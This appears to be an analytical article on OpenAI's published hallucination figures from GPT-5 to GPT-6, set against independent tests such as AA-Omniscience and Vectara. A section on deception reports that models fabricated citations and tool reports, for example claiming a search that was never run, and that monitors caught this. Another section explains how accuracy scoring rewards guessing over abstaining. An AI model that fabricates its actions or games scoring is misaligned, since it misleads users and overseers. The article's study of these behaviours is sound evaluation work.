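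If the gap between the two figures arose because GPT-5.4's responses were longer, users could narrow it by asking for shorter ones. In the example that started with 7.4 claims per response, keeping GPT-5.4 to that number raised the reduction in faulty responses from 18% to 32%. Shorter responses would help less if the gap came from clustered errors or very hard questions, because GPT-5.4 would still get many of those questions wrong.

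OpenAI's two percentages don't show how often GPT-5.4 was wrong, because very different error rates can produce nearly the same reductions. The worked examples for the three explanations start with errors in 5.8%, 20% and 80% of responses, and each gives reductions of 33% in false claims and 18% or 19% in faulty responses.

OpenAI did publish absolute rates when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, changed these to 2% and 9.4%, and then restored the original numbers. The relative reduction therefore went from 66% to 79% and back. Readers could see the effect of the revision because OpenAI had given both rates, but they couldn't judge how precise the rates were. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy,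 told Forlini that Astra's system card didn't even include the number of test items.

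## OpenAI's other factuality tests, from GPT-5 to the present

OpenAI has published factuality results for most of its main ChatGPT models since GPT-5 in August 2025. The reported improvements over the previous model range from a few percent to about 60%, which puts GPT-5.4's 33% reduction in false claims in the middle. OpenAI often changed the prompts, the baseline or the way it counted errors, so the size of each reduction depends on the test as well as the model.

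### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, its previous reasoning model, on several sets of questions, and the improvement ranged from 13% to more than 80%.

| Test | Browsing | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT prompts, false claims | On | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT prompts, responses with a major error | On | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |
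| LongFact and FActScore, false claims | On and off | – | – | Over 80% |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers | Off | 46% | 40% | 13% |

GPT-5 Thinking's largest gain came on LongFact and FActScore, public test sets that call for long, detailed answers. OpenAI reported that the model made over five times fewer factual errors on these sets than o3, with or without browsing. The gain was probably larger than on ordinary prompts because OpenAI had made long, open-ended factual answers a focus of its training.

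SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, each with a single correct answer, and OpenAI ran it without web access. GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% of them correctly and o3 answered 54%. GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it declined to answer about 5% of the questions, while o3 answered nearly all of them.

The effect of declining to answer is much clearer in the smaller GPT-5 Thinking mini. It got 26% of the questions wrong, compared with 75% for its predecessor, o4-mini, a relative reduction of 65%. It also got slightly fewer right, 22% instead of 24%. It declined to answer about half of the questions, while o4-mini declined about 1%. A model can therefore hallucinate far less without getting more answers right, which still benefits users who would otherwise have believed the wrong answers.

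OpenAI also compared GPT-5's fast version, meant for everyday questions, with GPT-4o on ordinary prompts with browsing on. OpenAI found that the share of false claims fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, a 26% reduction, and the share of responses with a major error fell from 20.6% to 11.6%, a 44% reduction. The fast version still made false claims about twice as often as GPT-5 Thinking, so switching from the fast version to GPT-5 Thinking could reduce false claims more than moving from GPT-4o to the fast version.

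### GPT-5.2, December 2025

OpenAI used ordinary ChatGPT prompts again for GPT-5.2 and published its results both in the launch announcement and in the system card. Aigazine took these rates from the card for three generations of reasoning models:

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

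When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, it advertised 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1 Thinking. The rates in the table show a 34% reduction in responses with errors and a reduction of about 47% in false claims. But GPT-5.1 had been less accurate than GPT-5, so part of this improvement only reversed that decline. GPT-5.2's rate of false claims was 27% lower than GPT-5's, and its rate of responses with errors was 21% lower.

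In the system card, OpenAI described the same results much more modestly, as "on par with (or slightly better)" than those of earlier models. Both descriptions are defensible, because three fewer faulty responses per hundred is a reduction of about a third, but few users would notice the change in a week of ordinary questions.

The announcement and the card give slightly different error rates for GPT-5.2. With search on, the announcement implies that 6.1% of responses contained an error, while the card gives 5.8%. Without search, the announcement implies 12.0%, while press reports on the card give 10.9%. OpenAI didn't explain the differences. Both sources give 8.8% for GPT-5.1 with search, so the announcement probably didn't use a stricter definition of an error. OpenAI may have run GPT-5.2 twice or tested slightly different versions of it. The 0.3-point difference with search is enough to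 change the relative reduction from GPT-5.1 from 31% to 34%, so small variations between runs can shift a published reduction by a few points.

Search reduced faulty responses more than the new model did. By the card's figures, turning on browsing cut GPT-5.2's faulty responses by 47%, from 10.9% to 5.8%, while replacing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 cut them by 34%. A developer running GPT-5.2 without search would have had more faulty responses than one running GPT-5.1 with it.

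OpenAI also reported that when GPT-5.2 Thinking could browse, fewer than 1% of its claims were false in each of the five subject areas examined, including law and finance. This is reassuring because the low average for all prompts, 0.8%, could have hidden a high error rate in law or finance. It doesn't show that the model was especially accurate in professional subjects, since the average was already below 1%.

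### GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026

With GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI turned from ordinary prompts to harder ones. One set covered high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and the other consisted of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI reported these reductions in hallucinations relative to earlier models:

| Prompts | With web access | Without web access |
|---|---|---|
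| High-stakes subjects | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Flagged conversations | 22.5% | 9.6% |

The model improved more with web access on both sets, and on flagged conversations the gain was more than twice as large. This could be because many of those conversations concern recent events or obscure details, which a model can look up but may not have learned in training. The Juan Soto question from OpenAI's demonstration is of that kind.

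OpenAI published these results two days before GPT-5.4's, which makes them the closest in time. If GPT-5.4 could search during its test, its 33% reduction in false claims was somewhat larger than the 22.5% reduction for GPT-5.3 Instant with search. If it could not, its reduction was more than three times the 9.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant without search. Either comparison is rough, because GPT-5.3 Instant is a fast model and GPT-5.4 is a reasoning model.

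OpenAI gave the four percentages in the launch announcement but no underlying error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), like the GPT-5.4 card, has no section on hallucinations. It reports HealthBench scores of 54.1% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 55.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant. GPT-5.3 Instant therefore hallucinated less on high-stakes subjects, including medicine, but gave slightly worse health answers overall. GPT-5.4's results show the same pattern.

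### What else OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4

#### Health answers

HealthBench measures more than factual accuracy. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, and an answer can lose points for leaving out a warning, failing to ask an important question or being hard to understand. Besides HealthBench Professional, OpenAI reports separate scores for HealthBench Hard, which uses a selection of difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on.

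OpenAI published the first set of scores below with GPT-5.4 in March. The second set comes from the July system card for GPT-5.6, in which OpenAI listed recomputed scores for its older models.

| Score, not adjusted for length | GPT-5.2, March | GPT-5.4, March | GPT-5.2, July | GPT-5.4, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 63.3% | 62.6% | 60.7% | 55.7% |
| Hard | 42.0% | 40.1% | 38.9% | 30.3% |
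| Consensus | 94.5% | 96.6% | 94.7% | 96.4% |
| Professional | – | – | 50.0% | 51.9% |

In March the two models scored about the same. In the later scores, GPT-5.4 was five points behind on HealthBench and almost nine behind on HealthBench Hard, though still slightly ahead on HealthBench Consensus and HealthBench Professional.

Much of the change comes from answer length. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench because they have more chances to meet the criteria. GPT-5.4's answers were longer than GPT-5.2's in March and shorter in the later run. OpenAI now corrects for length by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. With that correction, GPT-5.4 trails GPT-5.2 by 2.8 points in the later run. Applying the same correction to the March scores widens the gap from 0.7 points to about 4.5. At equal length, GPT-5.4 probably gave somewhat worse answers on HealthBench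 than GPT-5.2 in both runs.

This is compatible with the 33% figure. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for missing context much less often than GPT-5.2, and named this as GPT-5.4's main weakness when information might be missing. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. If a model replied with the standard adult dose and several true statements about the medicine, a grader that checks claims one by one would find no error, but a physician would say the model should have asked about the weight first. GPT-5.4 could easily have made fewer false claims than GPT-5.2 and still handled such questions worse.

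#### Deception and fabricated facts

OpenAI also checked GPT-5.4 for deception, which partly overlaps with hallucination. It counts an answer as deceptive when the answer misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by reporting a search the model never ran. An answer that gives a wrong date because the model learned the wrong date is not deceptive in this sense.

In December, OpenAI had checked large samples of real traffic for deception, using monitors that read the model's reasoning. The monitors found deception in 1.6% of cases for GPT-5.2 Thinking, slightly less often than for GPT-5 and significantly less often than for GPT-5.1. This included fabricated facts and citations, false reports about tools, and more confidence than the model's reasoning supported. GPT-5.1 also did worst in the factuality test, although the two tests measure different things.

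OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 with the same simulation it used for disallowed content, in which the model rewrote the last reply in conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking. These conversations were broadly representative of real traffic, whereas the flagged prompts came from known failures. OpenAI showed the results in a chart and didn't discuss fabricated facts separately. It concluded only that the launch was unlikely to produce "very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behavior.

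That is much weaker than a claim of improvement, and the method probably could not have supported a stronger one. In July, OpenAI compared a later version of this simulation with what had happened in ChatGPT and found that its estimates for different kinds of misbehavior were typically off by a factor of 1.5. That error is as large as a one-third reduction. OpenAI also noted that the model that flags fabricated facts is less precise than its other judges, so more of its flags are false alarms. The deception check can therefore help rule out a drastic worsening, but it can neither confirm nor refute the claimed 33% reduction.

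#### Finding facts on the web

Among related tests, GPT-5.4 improved most clearly on BrowseComp, a web-search test, scoring 82.7% compared with GPT-5.2's 65.8%. The share of wrong answers fell by about half, from 34.2% to 17.3%.

Better searching should reduce factual errors, since a model that finds the right page is less likely to guess. But some of the 17-point gain may come from changes in OpenAI's search system and the web between the two tests, which OpenAI did not separate from the model's own improvement. A developer who connected GPT-5.4 to a different search engine might therefore have seen a smaller gain.

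BrowseComp is also a poor measure of accuracy on easier questions. Its questions are deliberately hard, with short answers that are easy to check. Most people ask ChatGPT for explanations, advice or summaries, where the model may find a good source immediately and still misreport it. Later models have left little room for improvement on the test. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

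### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6

In April 2026, OpenAI reported factuality gains for GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.4 of 23% for claims and 3% for responses. In May, it reported larger gains for GPT-5.5 Instant over GPT-5.3 Instant, with 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of baseline can affect the result. In July, OpenAI found that the model made "slightly fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations. In August, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on three sets of prompts, one of which also consisted of flagged conversations. The August version was a different model, an update for ChatGPT, but OpenAI had also changed the baseline to GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model that the update replaced. A fast model is easier to beat than a reasoning model,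 which probably explains much of the difference between "slightly fewer" and 60%.

The August results also include GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model. It reduced errors by over 60% on high-stakes prompts, but by only about 30% on flagged conversations and on ordinary prompts that called for many facts. If OpenAI had published only the high-stakes figure, Luna would have looked as accurate as Sol.

OpenAI tested the GPT-6 models on flagged conversations but gave no percentages in the text. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, states that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the mistake a user had flagged. The gains were largest at very low reasoning settings. On 22 September OpenAI added similar results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, each compared with the GPT-5.6 model of the same name.

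For these models, OpenAI measured how many responses contained an error and how many repeated the flagged mistake, but not the share of false claims. The change makes some sense, because a count of repeated mistakes is easy to understand and doesn't depend on how a grader divides an answer into claims. But OpenAI no longer reports the share of false claims, so no GPT-6 figure corresponds directly to GPT-5.4's 33%.

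The hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly come from a different kind of test and so don't fill this gap. In the launch announcement, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The 12.2% rate is 2.9 times the 4.2% rate, which fits that description. Such a test would catch a model that says it can send an email when it has no access to email, but not one that gives the wrong date for a battle.

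### Why the percentages can't be multiplied

The table lists the comparisons that OpenAI published for its main models. A dash means that OpenAI did not give the browsing setting with the result.

| Date | New model and baseline | Prompts | Browsing | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking vs o3 | Ordinary | On | 65% in false claims, 78% in responses with a major error |
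| August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking vs o3 | LongFact and FActScore | On and off | Over 80% in false claims |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking vs GPT-5.1 Thinking | Ordinary | On | 30% in responses with an error |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant vs earlier models | High-stakes | On / off | 26.8% / 19.7% in hallucinations |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant vs earlier models | Flagged | On / off | 22.5% / 9.6% in hallucinations |
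| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 vs GPT-5.2 | Flagged | – | 33% in false claims, 18% in responses with an error |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 vs GPT-5.4 | Flagged | – | 23% in false claims, 3% in responses with an error |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant vs GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | – | 52.5% in false claims |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant vs GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged | – | 37.3% in false claims |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol vs GPT-5.5 | Flagged | – | "Slightly fewer" errors |
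| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (updated) vs GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy, flagged and high-stakes | – | About 60% in error rates |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged | – | "Substantially fewer" errors |

Multiplying these reductions gives the correct total only if GPT-5.4 had the same error rate in both comparisons, first as the new model and then as the baseline. In that case, 33% fewer false claims from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and 23% fewer from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would give GPT-5.5 0.67 × 0.77 = 0.52 times GPT-5.2's error rate, a total reduction of 48%.

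OpenAI's results for GPT-5 Thinking show how misleading it can be to compare error rates across tests. In August 2025, OpenAI found that 4.5% of the model's claims were false and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. Four months later, Aigazine reported rates of 1.1% and 7.3% for the same model. Both tests used ordinary ChatGPT prompts, and OpenAI described the two measures in almost the same words, yet the claim-level rate fell by three-quarters while the response-level rate rose by half. GPT-5 Thinking may have changed a little in between, but a change in the prompts or the grader is a much better explanation for such large moves in opposite directions.

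In the December test, GPT-5.2's rate of false claims was 27% lower than GPT-5's, and its rate of responses with a major error was 21% lower. Comparing GPT-5's August rates with GPT-5.2's December rates would wrongly suggest that false claims fell by 82%, from 4.5% to 0.8%, and that responses with a major error became 21% more common.

Multiplying the reductions over several generations produces a contradiction. In the August 2025 test, 12.7% of o3's claims were false. Applying the reductions for GPT-5 (65%), GPT-5.2 relative to GPT-5 (27%), GPT-5.4 (33%) and GPT-5.5 (23%) gives a rate of about 1.7% for GPT-5.5. That is about twice the 0.8% OpenAI had already measured for GPT-5.2, two models earlier, even though every step in the calculation was an improvement.

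The 33% and 23% figures are more comparable than most, because both compare reasoning models on flagged conversations. But OpenAI may have added new conversations between March and April, including some that users had flagged with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 would then have had a higher error rate on the April test than on the March one, making GPT-5.5 look better by comparison. GPT-5.4's version or settings may also have changed between the two tests, since its HealthBench scores were lower when OpenAI recomputed them for a later card. A total reduction of 48% is possible, but the two published figures aren't enough to establish it.

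The direction of the results is more trustworthy than the total. OpenAI found fewer errors in every comparison in the table, across several kinds of prompts and with both fast and reasoning models. At least some of this probably reflects real progress, but OpenAI chose which comparisons to publish. We can see that GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 only because the December card included all three models.

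To measure the total, OpenAI would have to test all its models on the same prompts, with the same grader and settings. It already does this for health, and in July it published HealthBench scores for eight models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, in a single table. A similar table for flagged conversations would show how GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and the later models compare.

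## AA-Omniscience: how often GPT-5.4 guessed when it did not know

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gives every model the same questions and grades all the answers the same way, so its results are easier to compare than OpenAI's. On its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.4 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5.2 but gave about as many wrong answers. Its hallucination rate was 89%, up from 80% for GPT-5.2, but Artificial Analysis defines this rate in an unusual way, so the increase does not necessarily mean a large step backwards.

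### How the test works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis built the test. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, then filtered and revised them so that each had one short, exact answer. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tried them on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. One example asks which county contained a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court.

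The questions are closed-book, so a model must answer from what it learned in training, without search or documents. The instructions tell it to give only the answer and to be clear if it doesn't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

A grader model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct because it is less precise, and 28.0 is incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know, the response counts as not attempted, even if it also names possible answers.

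Artificial Analysis calculates three measures from these marks:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model that gives as many wrong answers as correct ones scores 0. Declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points.

### GPT-5.4's results per 100 questions

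At xhigh reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of about 50% and a hallucination rate of 89%, which means it gave a wrong answer to 89% of the questions it did not get right. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 50 right and 44 wrong, and it abstained or gave a partially correct answer on the other 6 or so. Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones gives an index close to 6.

The 89% is the share of false answers among the questions GPT-5.4 failed to answer correctly. About 44% of all its responses were false, as were about 47% of the responses that were either right or wrong.

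The hallucination rate is easy to misinterpret. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* defined it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that definition, correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* calculated that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one, apparently by dividing its 86% hallucination rate by its 57% accuracy. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right, so it gave about 37 wrong answers for every 57 correct ones, a ratio of 0.65.

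The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a conflicting figure of +10 for GPT-5.4's index in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, a review published soon after launch. With 50% accuracy, an index of +10 would require 40 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of 80%, not 89%.

The results for GPT-5.5 also point to an index of about 6. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.4, and the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page gave GPT-5.5 a score of 20. The Decoder also described GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% as a modest improvement, so GPT-5.4's rate must have been higher. Mowshowitz may have used an early score that Artificial Analysis later revised, or the figure may come from a mix-up with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's programming model, whose results work out to an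 index of 9.9.

### Did GPT-5.4 give fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.2?

Just before GPT-5.4's release, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed GPT-5.2 at xhigh with an accuracy of 43.8% and a hallucination rate of 79.7%. The same calculation gives these results:

| Per 100 questions, at xhigh effort | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43.8 | 50 |
| Wrong | 44.8 | 44.5 |
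| Abstained or partially correct | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 89% |
| Index | −1.0 | 5.5 |

The number of wrong answers hardly changed. It may have risen or fallen slightly, because GPT-5.4's two rates are rounded and the true number could be anywhere from about 43.8 to 45.2. The gain of about six correct answers is much clearer. The gain in the index is also much clearer, because results vary little between runs. When Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, each model's index had a standard deviation equivalent to less than half a point.

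The hallucination rate rose because GPT-5.4 gave about as many wrong answers as GPT-5.2 but missed fewer questions overall. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.2 missed about 56 and answered 45 of those wrongly, or 80%. GPT-5.4 missed 50 and answered 44 or 45 of those wrongly, or 89%.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model gives fewer wrong answers. GPT-5.3-Codex gave 41.9 wrong answers per 100 questions, about three fewer than GPT-5.2, but its hallucination rate was higher, at 87%. It answered so many more questions correctly that wrong answers made up a larger share of the rest.

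These totals don't show what happened on individual questions. GPT-5.4 may have correctly answered most of the questions on which GPT-5.2 abstained. Or it may have corrected some of GPT-5.2's wrong answers but guessed wrongly on questions where GPT-5.2 abstained. Users would care about the difference, because in the second case they would get false answers in place of abstentions.

Reasoning effort also affects the number of wrong answers. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 gave 37.7 correct and 37.7 wrong answers per 100 questions, with 24.6 abstentions or partially correct answers. Raising the effort to xhigh added about six correct answers and seven wrong ones. GPT-5.4 at xhigh gave 18% more wrong answers than GPT-5.2 at medium, but most or all of that difference came from the setting. GPT-5.4 may also have abstained more at lower settings, which many people would have used.

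### Is the hallucination rate a fair measure?

One objection is that the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and these differ from model to model. GPT-5.4 knew more of the answers than GPT-5.2, so the questions it missed were probably harder on average.

A model that knows very little can also do extremely well on this measure. In a later version of the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model with that rate almost never gives a wrong answer, but it could achieve this by declining nearly every question.

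"Not knowing" also covers different kinds of failure. A model may lack the answer and invent one, or it may have learned a false date and repeat it with good reason to be confident. Being more willing to abstain would help in the first case but not the second. Some answers marked wrong are also nearly right. In one example from the grading instructions, the correct answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, and "1.5" counts as incorrect.

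False answers are harmful when the model doesn't know, because people often ask about things they can't judge for themselves and depend on the model to tell them when to look elsewhere. GPT-5.2 abstained or gave a partially correct answer on about one in five of the questions it failed to get right, and GPT-5.4 did so on about one in nine. Someone who checked an answer only when the model expressed doubt would have caught fewer of GPT-5.4's failures than of GPT-5.2's.

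I think the reply is a good reason to report the rate, but not to judge a model by it alone. GPT-5.4's definite answers were right 53% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.2's 49%, even though it warned users about a smaller share of its failures.

### How much should a wrong answer cost?

The index combines knowledge and caution in one number, but it can hide large differences between models:

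| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partially correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 40.7 | 48.7 | 10.6 | −8 |
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 37.6 | 32.0 | 30.4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh effort | 50 | 44.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max effort | 46.4 | 32.9 | 20.7 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh effort | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55.3 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 33 |

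GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-5.1 have the same index score, but GPT-5.4 gave about 12 more correct answers and about 12 more wrong ones per 100 questions. They tie only because the index subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract half a point, which would put GPT-5.4 ahead, 28 to 22. For a lawyer who thinks a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, GPT-5.1 would be clearly better, scoring −58 to GPT-5.4's −84, but both would score below a model that declined every question, which would get 0.

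GPT-5.4 scores higher than GPT-5.2 at any of these penalties because it gave more correct answers and about the same number of wrong ones.

Among the leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.4 was unusually likely to guess rather than abstain. Claude Opus 4.6 gave fewer correct answers than GPT-5.4, but also about a quarter fewer wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.4 and more correct ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that their questions, which GPT-5 wrote, could favor models in the GPT-5 family. If so, the bias would have helped GPT-5.4 against the Claude and Gemini models but would matter less in a comparison with GPT-5.2.

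### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, blames much of the problem on how developers test their models. Jackson and colleagues summarize the paper as arguing that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention, which reinforces overconfidence late in training. According to Live in the Future, a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026, two days before GPT-5.5's release, also argued against accuracy-only benchmarks.

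If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even if the model is only 10% sure.

If a wrong answer costs one point, as on the AA-Omniscience index, the average gain from a guess becomes:

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

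Guessing now pays only if the model is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of half a point, it pays above 33%.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the rest, while the other guesses and gets 5 right and 45 wrong. The guessing model has higher accuracy, 55% to 50%, but a lower index score, 10 to 50. A company that wants to top an accuracy leaderboard therefore has a reason to train its model to guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) launch post makes this point about companies as well as their models, and notes that guessing can be useful elsewhere, such as in programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be worth making.

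GPT-5.4's results fit the argument, since its accuracy rose while its abstentions and partially correct answers fell by about half, but they don't prove that scoring incentives were the cause. GPT-5.1 abstained far more often than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 then reversed most of that change, so OpenAI's models did not become steadily more likely to answer with each release. GPT-5.2 also abstained much less at xhigh than at medium effort. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to settle on an answer, right or wrong.

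The test's instructions may also contribute to the guessing. They state that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but don't specify how sure the model should be before it answers. A model that is 40% sure might reasonably guess, although guessing at that confidence lowers its index score on average. The instructions also call for only the answer, so the model has little opportunity to add that it is unsure, as it could in ChatGPT.

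### Why this result is compatible with the 33% figure

OpenAI's 33% figure is the relative reduction in the share of claims that were false. The closest equivalent on AA-Omniscience is the share of answers that were wrong, excluding abstentions and partially correct answers. That share fell from 50.6% for GPT-5.2 to about 47.1% for GPT-5.4, a relative reduction of about 7%. GPT-5.4 improved on both tests, but much less on AA-Omniscience.

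The difference in questions probably explains much of the gap. AA-Omniscience tests obscure facts that a model can know only from training. The flagged prompts came from real conversations, and a long answer to one can contain many claims that the model knows, can work out or can take from the conversation. If GPT-5.4 could search the web in OpenAI's test, it could also have looked up facts that it would have had to guess on AA-Omniscience.

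For example, suppose GPT-5.2 made 100 claims in answer to flagged prompts, and six were false. Four were careless mistakes it could have avoided by reasoning or searching better, and two were guesses about obscure facts. If GPT-5.4 made half as many careless mistakes but guessed wrong just as often, it would make four false claims, a reduction of 33%. A test made up only of obscure facts would show no improvement.

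The AA-Omniscience results therefore limit how widely OpenAI's figure applies, without refuting it. A developer who used GPT-5.4 without search on specialized questions like these had no reason to expect a third fewer false answers. The 44% error rate is also specific to this test, because Jackson and colleagues chose the questions to be difficult for leading models, and most people ask easier ones.

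### Scores since GPT-5.4

Later models did much better on the original questions. GPT-5.5 gave about 37 wrong answers per 100, roughly 17% fewer than GPT-5.4, even though it abstained about as rarely. GPT-6 Astra later led the original leaderboard with an index of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. It also now uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, so GPT-5.4 would probably score below 6.

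Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply about 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions or partially correct answers per 100 questions, so even this model gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right. The lowest hallucination rate was 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models.

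## Other independent tests: summaries, false premises and cited facts

AA-Omniscience covers only questions that a model must answer from memory. Three other independent tests cover different kinds of error. Vectara's leaderboard measures errors in summaries, BullshitBench measures how models respond to nonsensical questions, and HalluHard measures whether models' answers on expert topics match the sources they cite. None repeats OpenAI's test on flagged prompts or shows whether GPT-5.4 made a third fewer factual errors than GPT-5.2, but they count errors that OpenAI's test could miss. HalluHard also shows how much search and reasoning effort can change an error rate.

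| Test | Task | What counts as an error | Would the flagged-prompt test catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summarize an article | The article doesn't support the summary | Only if the unsupported statement is false |
| BullshitBench | Answer a nonsensical question | The model plays along | Only if it also makes false claims |
| HalluHard | Answer expert questions with citations | The source is wrong or doesn't support the claim | An invented source, probably; a true claim with the wrong source, probably not |

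### Summaries of a supplied article

Vectara sells software that detects and corrects hallucinations. For its leaderboard, it asks every model to summarize the same articles, using only the information in each article and keeping the summary under 20% of the article's length. A detector model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries below that threshold.

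This is a response-level rate, so a summary with five invented details counts the same as a summary with one. The rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarize, so a model could look accurate by declining the difficult ones. Vectara therefore also reports an "answer rate".

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) explains why the company tests summaries rather than general questions. Judging any answer to any question would require knowing the truth about everything, while HHEM only has to compare a summary with one article. Vectara considers the result a "good analogue" for a model's overall truthfulness, and a good guide to systems in which a model summarizes search results.

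The link to search results is convincing, but the one to overall truthfulness is weaker. On the April 2025 leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated in 6.8% of its summaries and GPT-4o in 1.5%, although both models' summaries averaged about 78 words. In OpenAI's August 2025 test on ordinary ChatGPT prompts with browsing, they made false claims at almost the same rate, 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. Even a large gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on summaries would therefore be weak evidence about the 33% figure.

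Vectara introduced a harder set of articles in late 2025 because the best models had nearly the same scores on the old one. The old set had 1,000 short documents, mostly news, and Vectara calculated the rates from the 831 that every model had summarized. The gap between GPT-4o's 1.5% and the leader's 0.7% therefore amounts to about six summaries, which could easily be chance.

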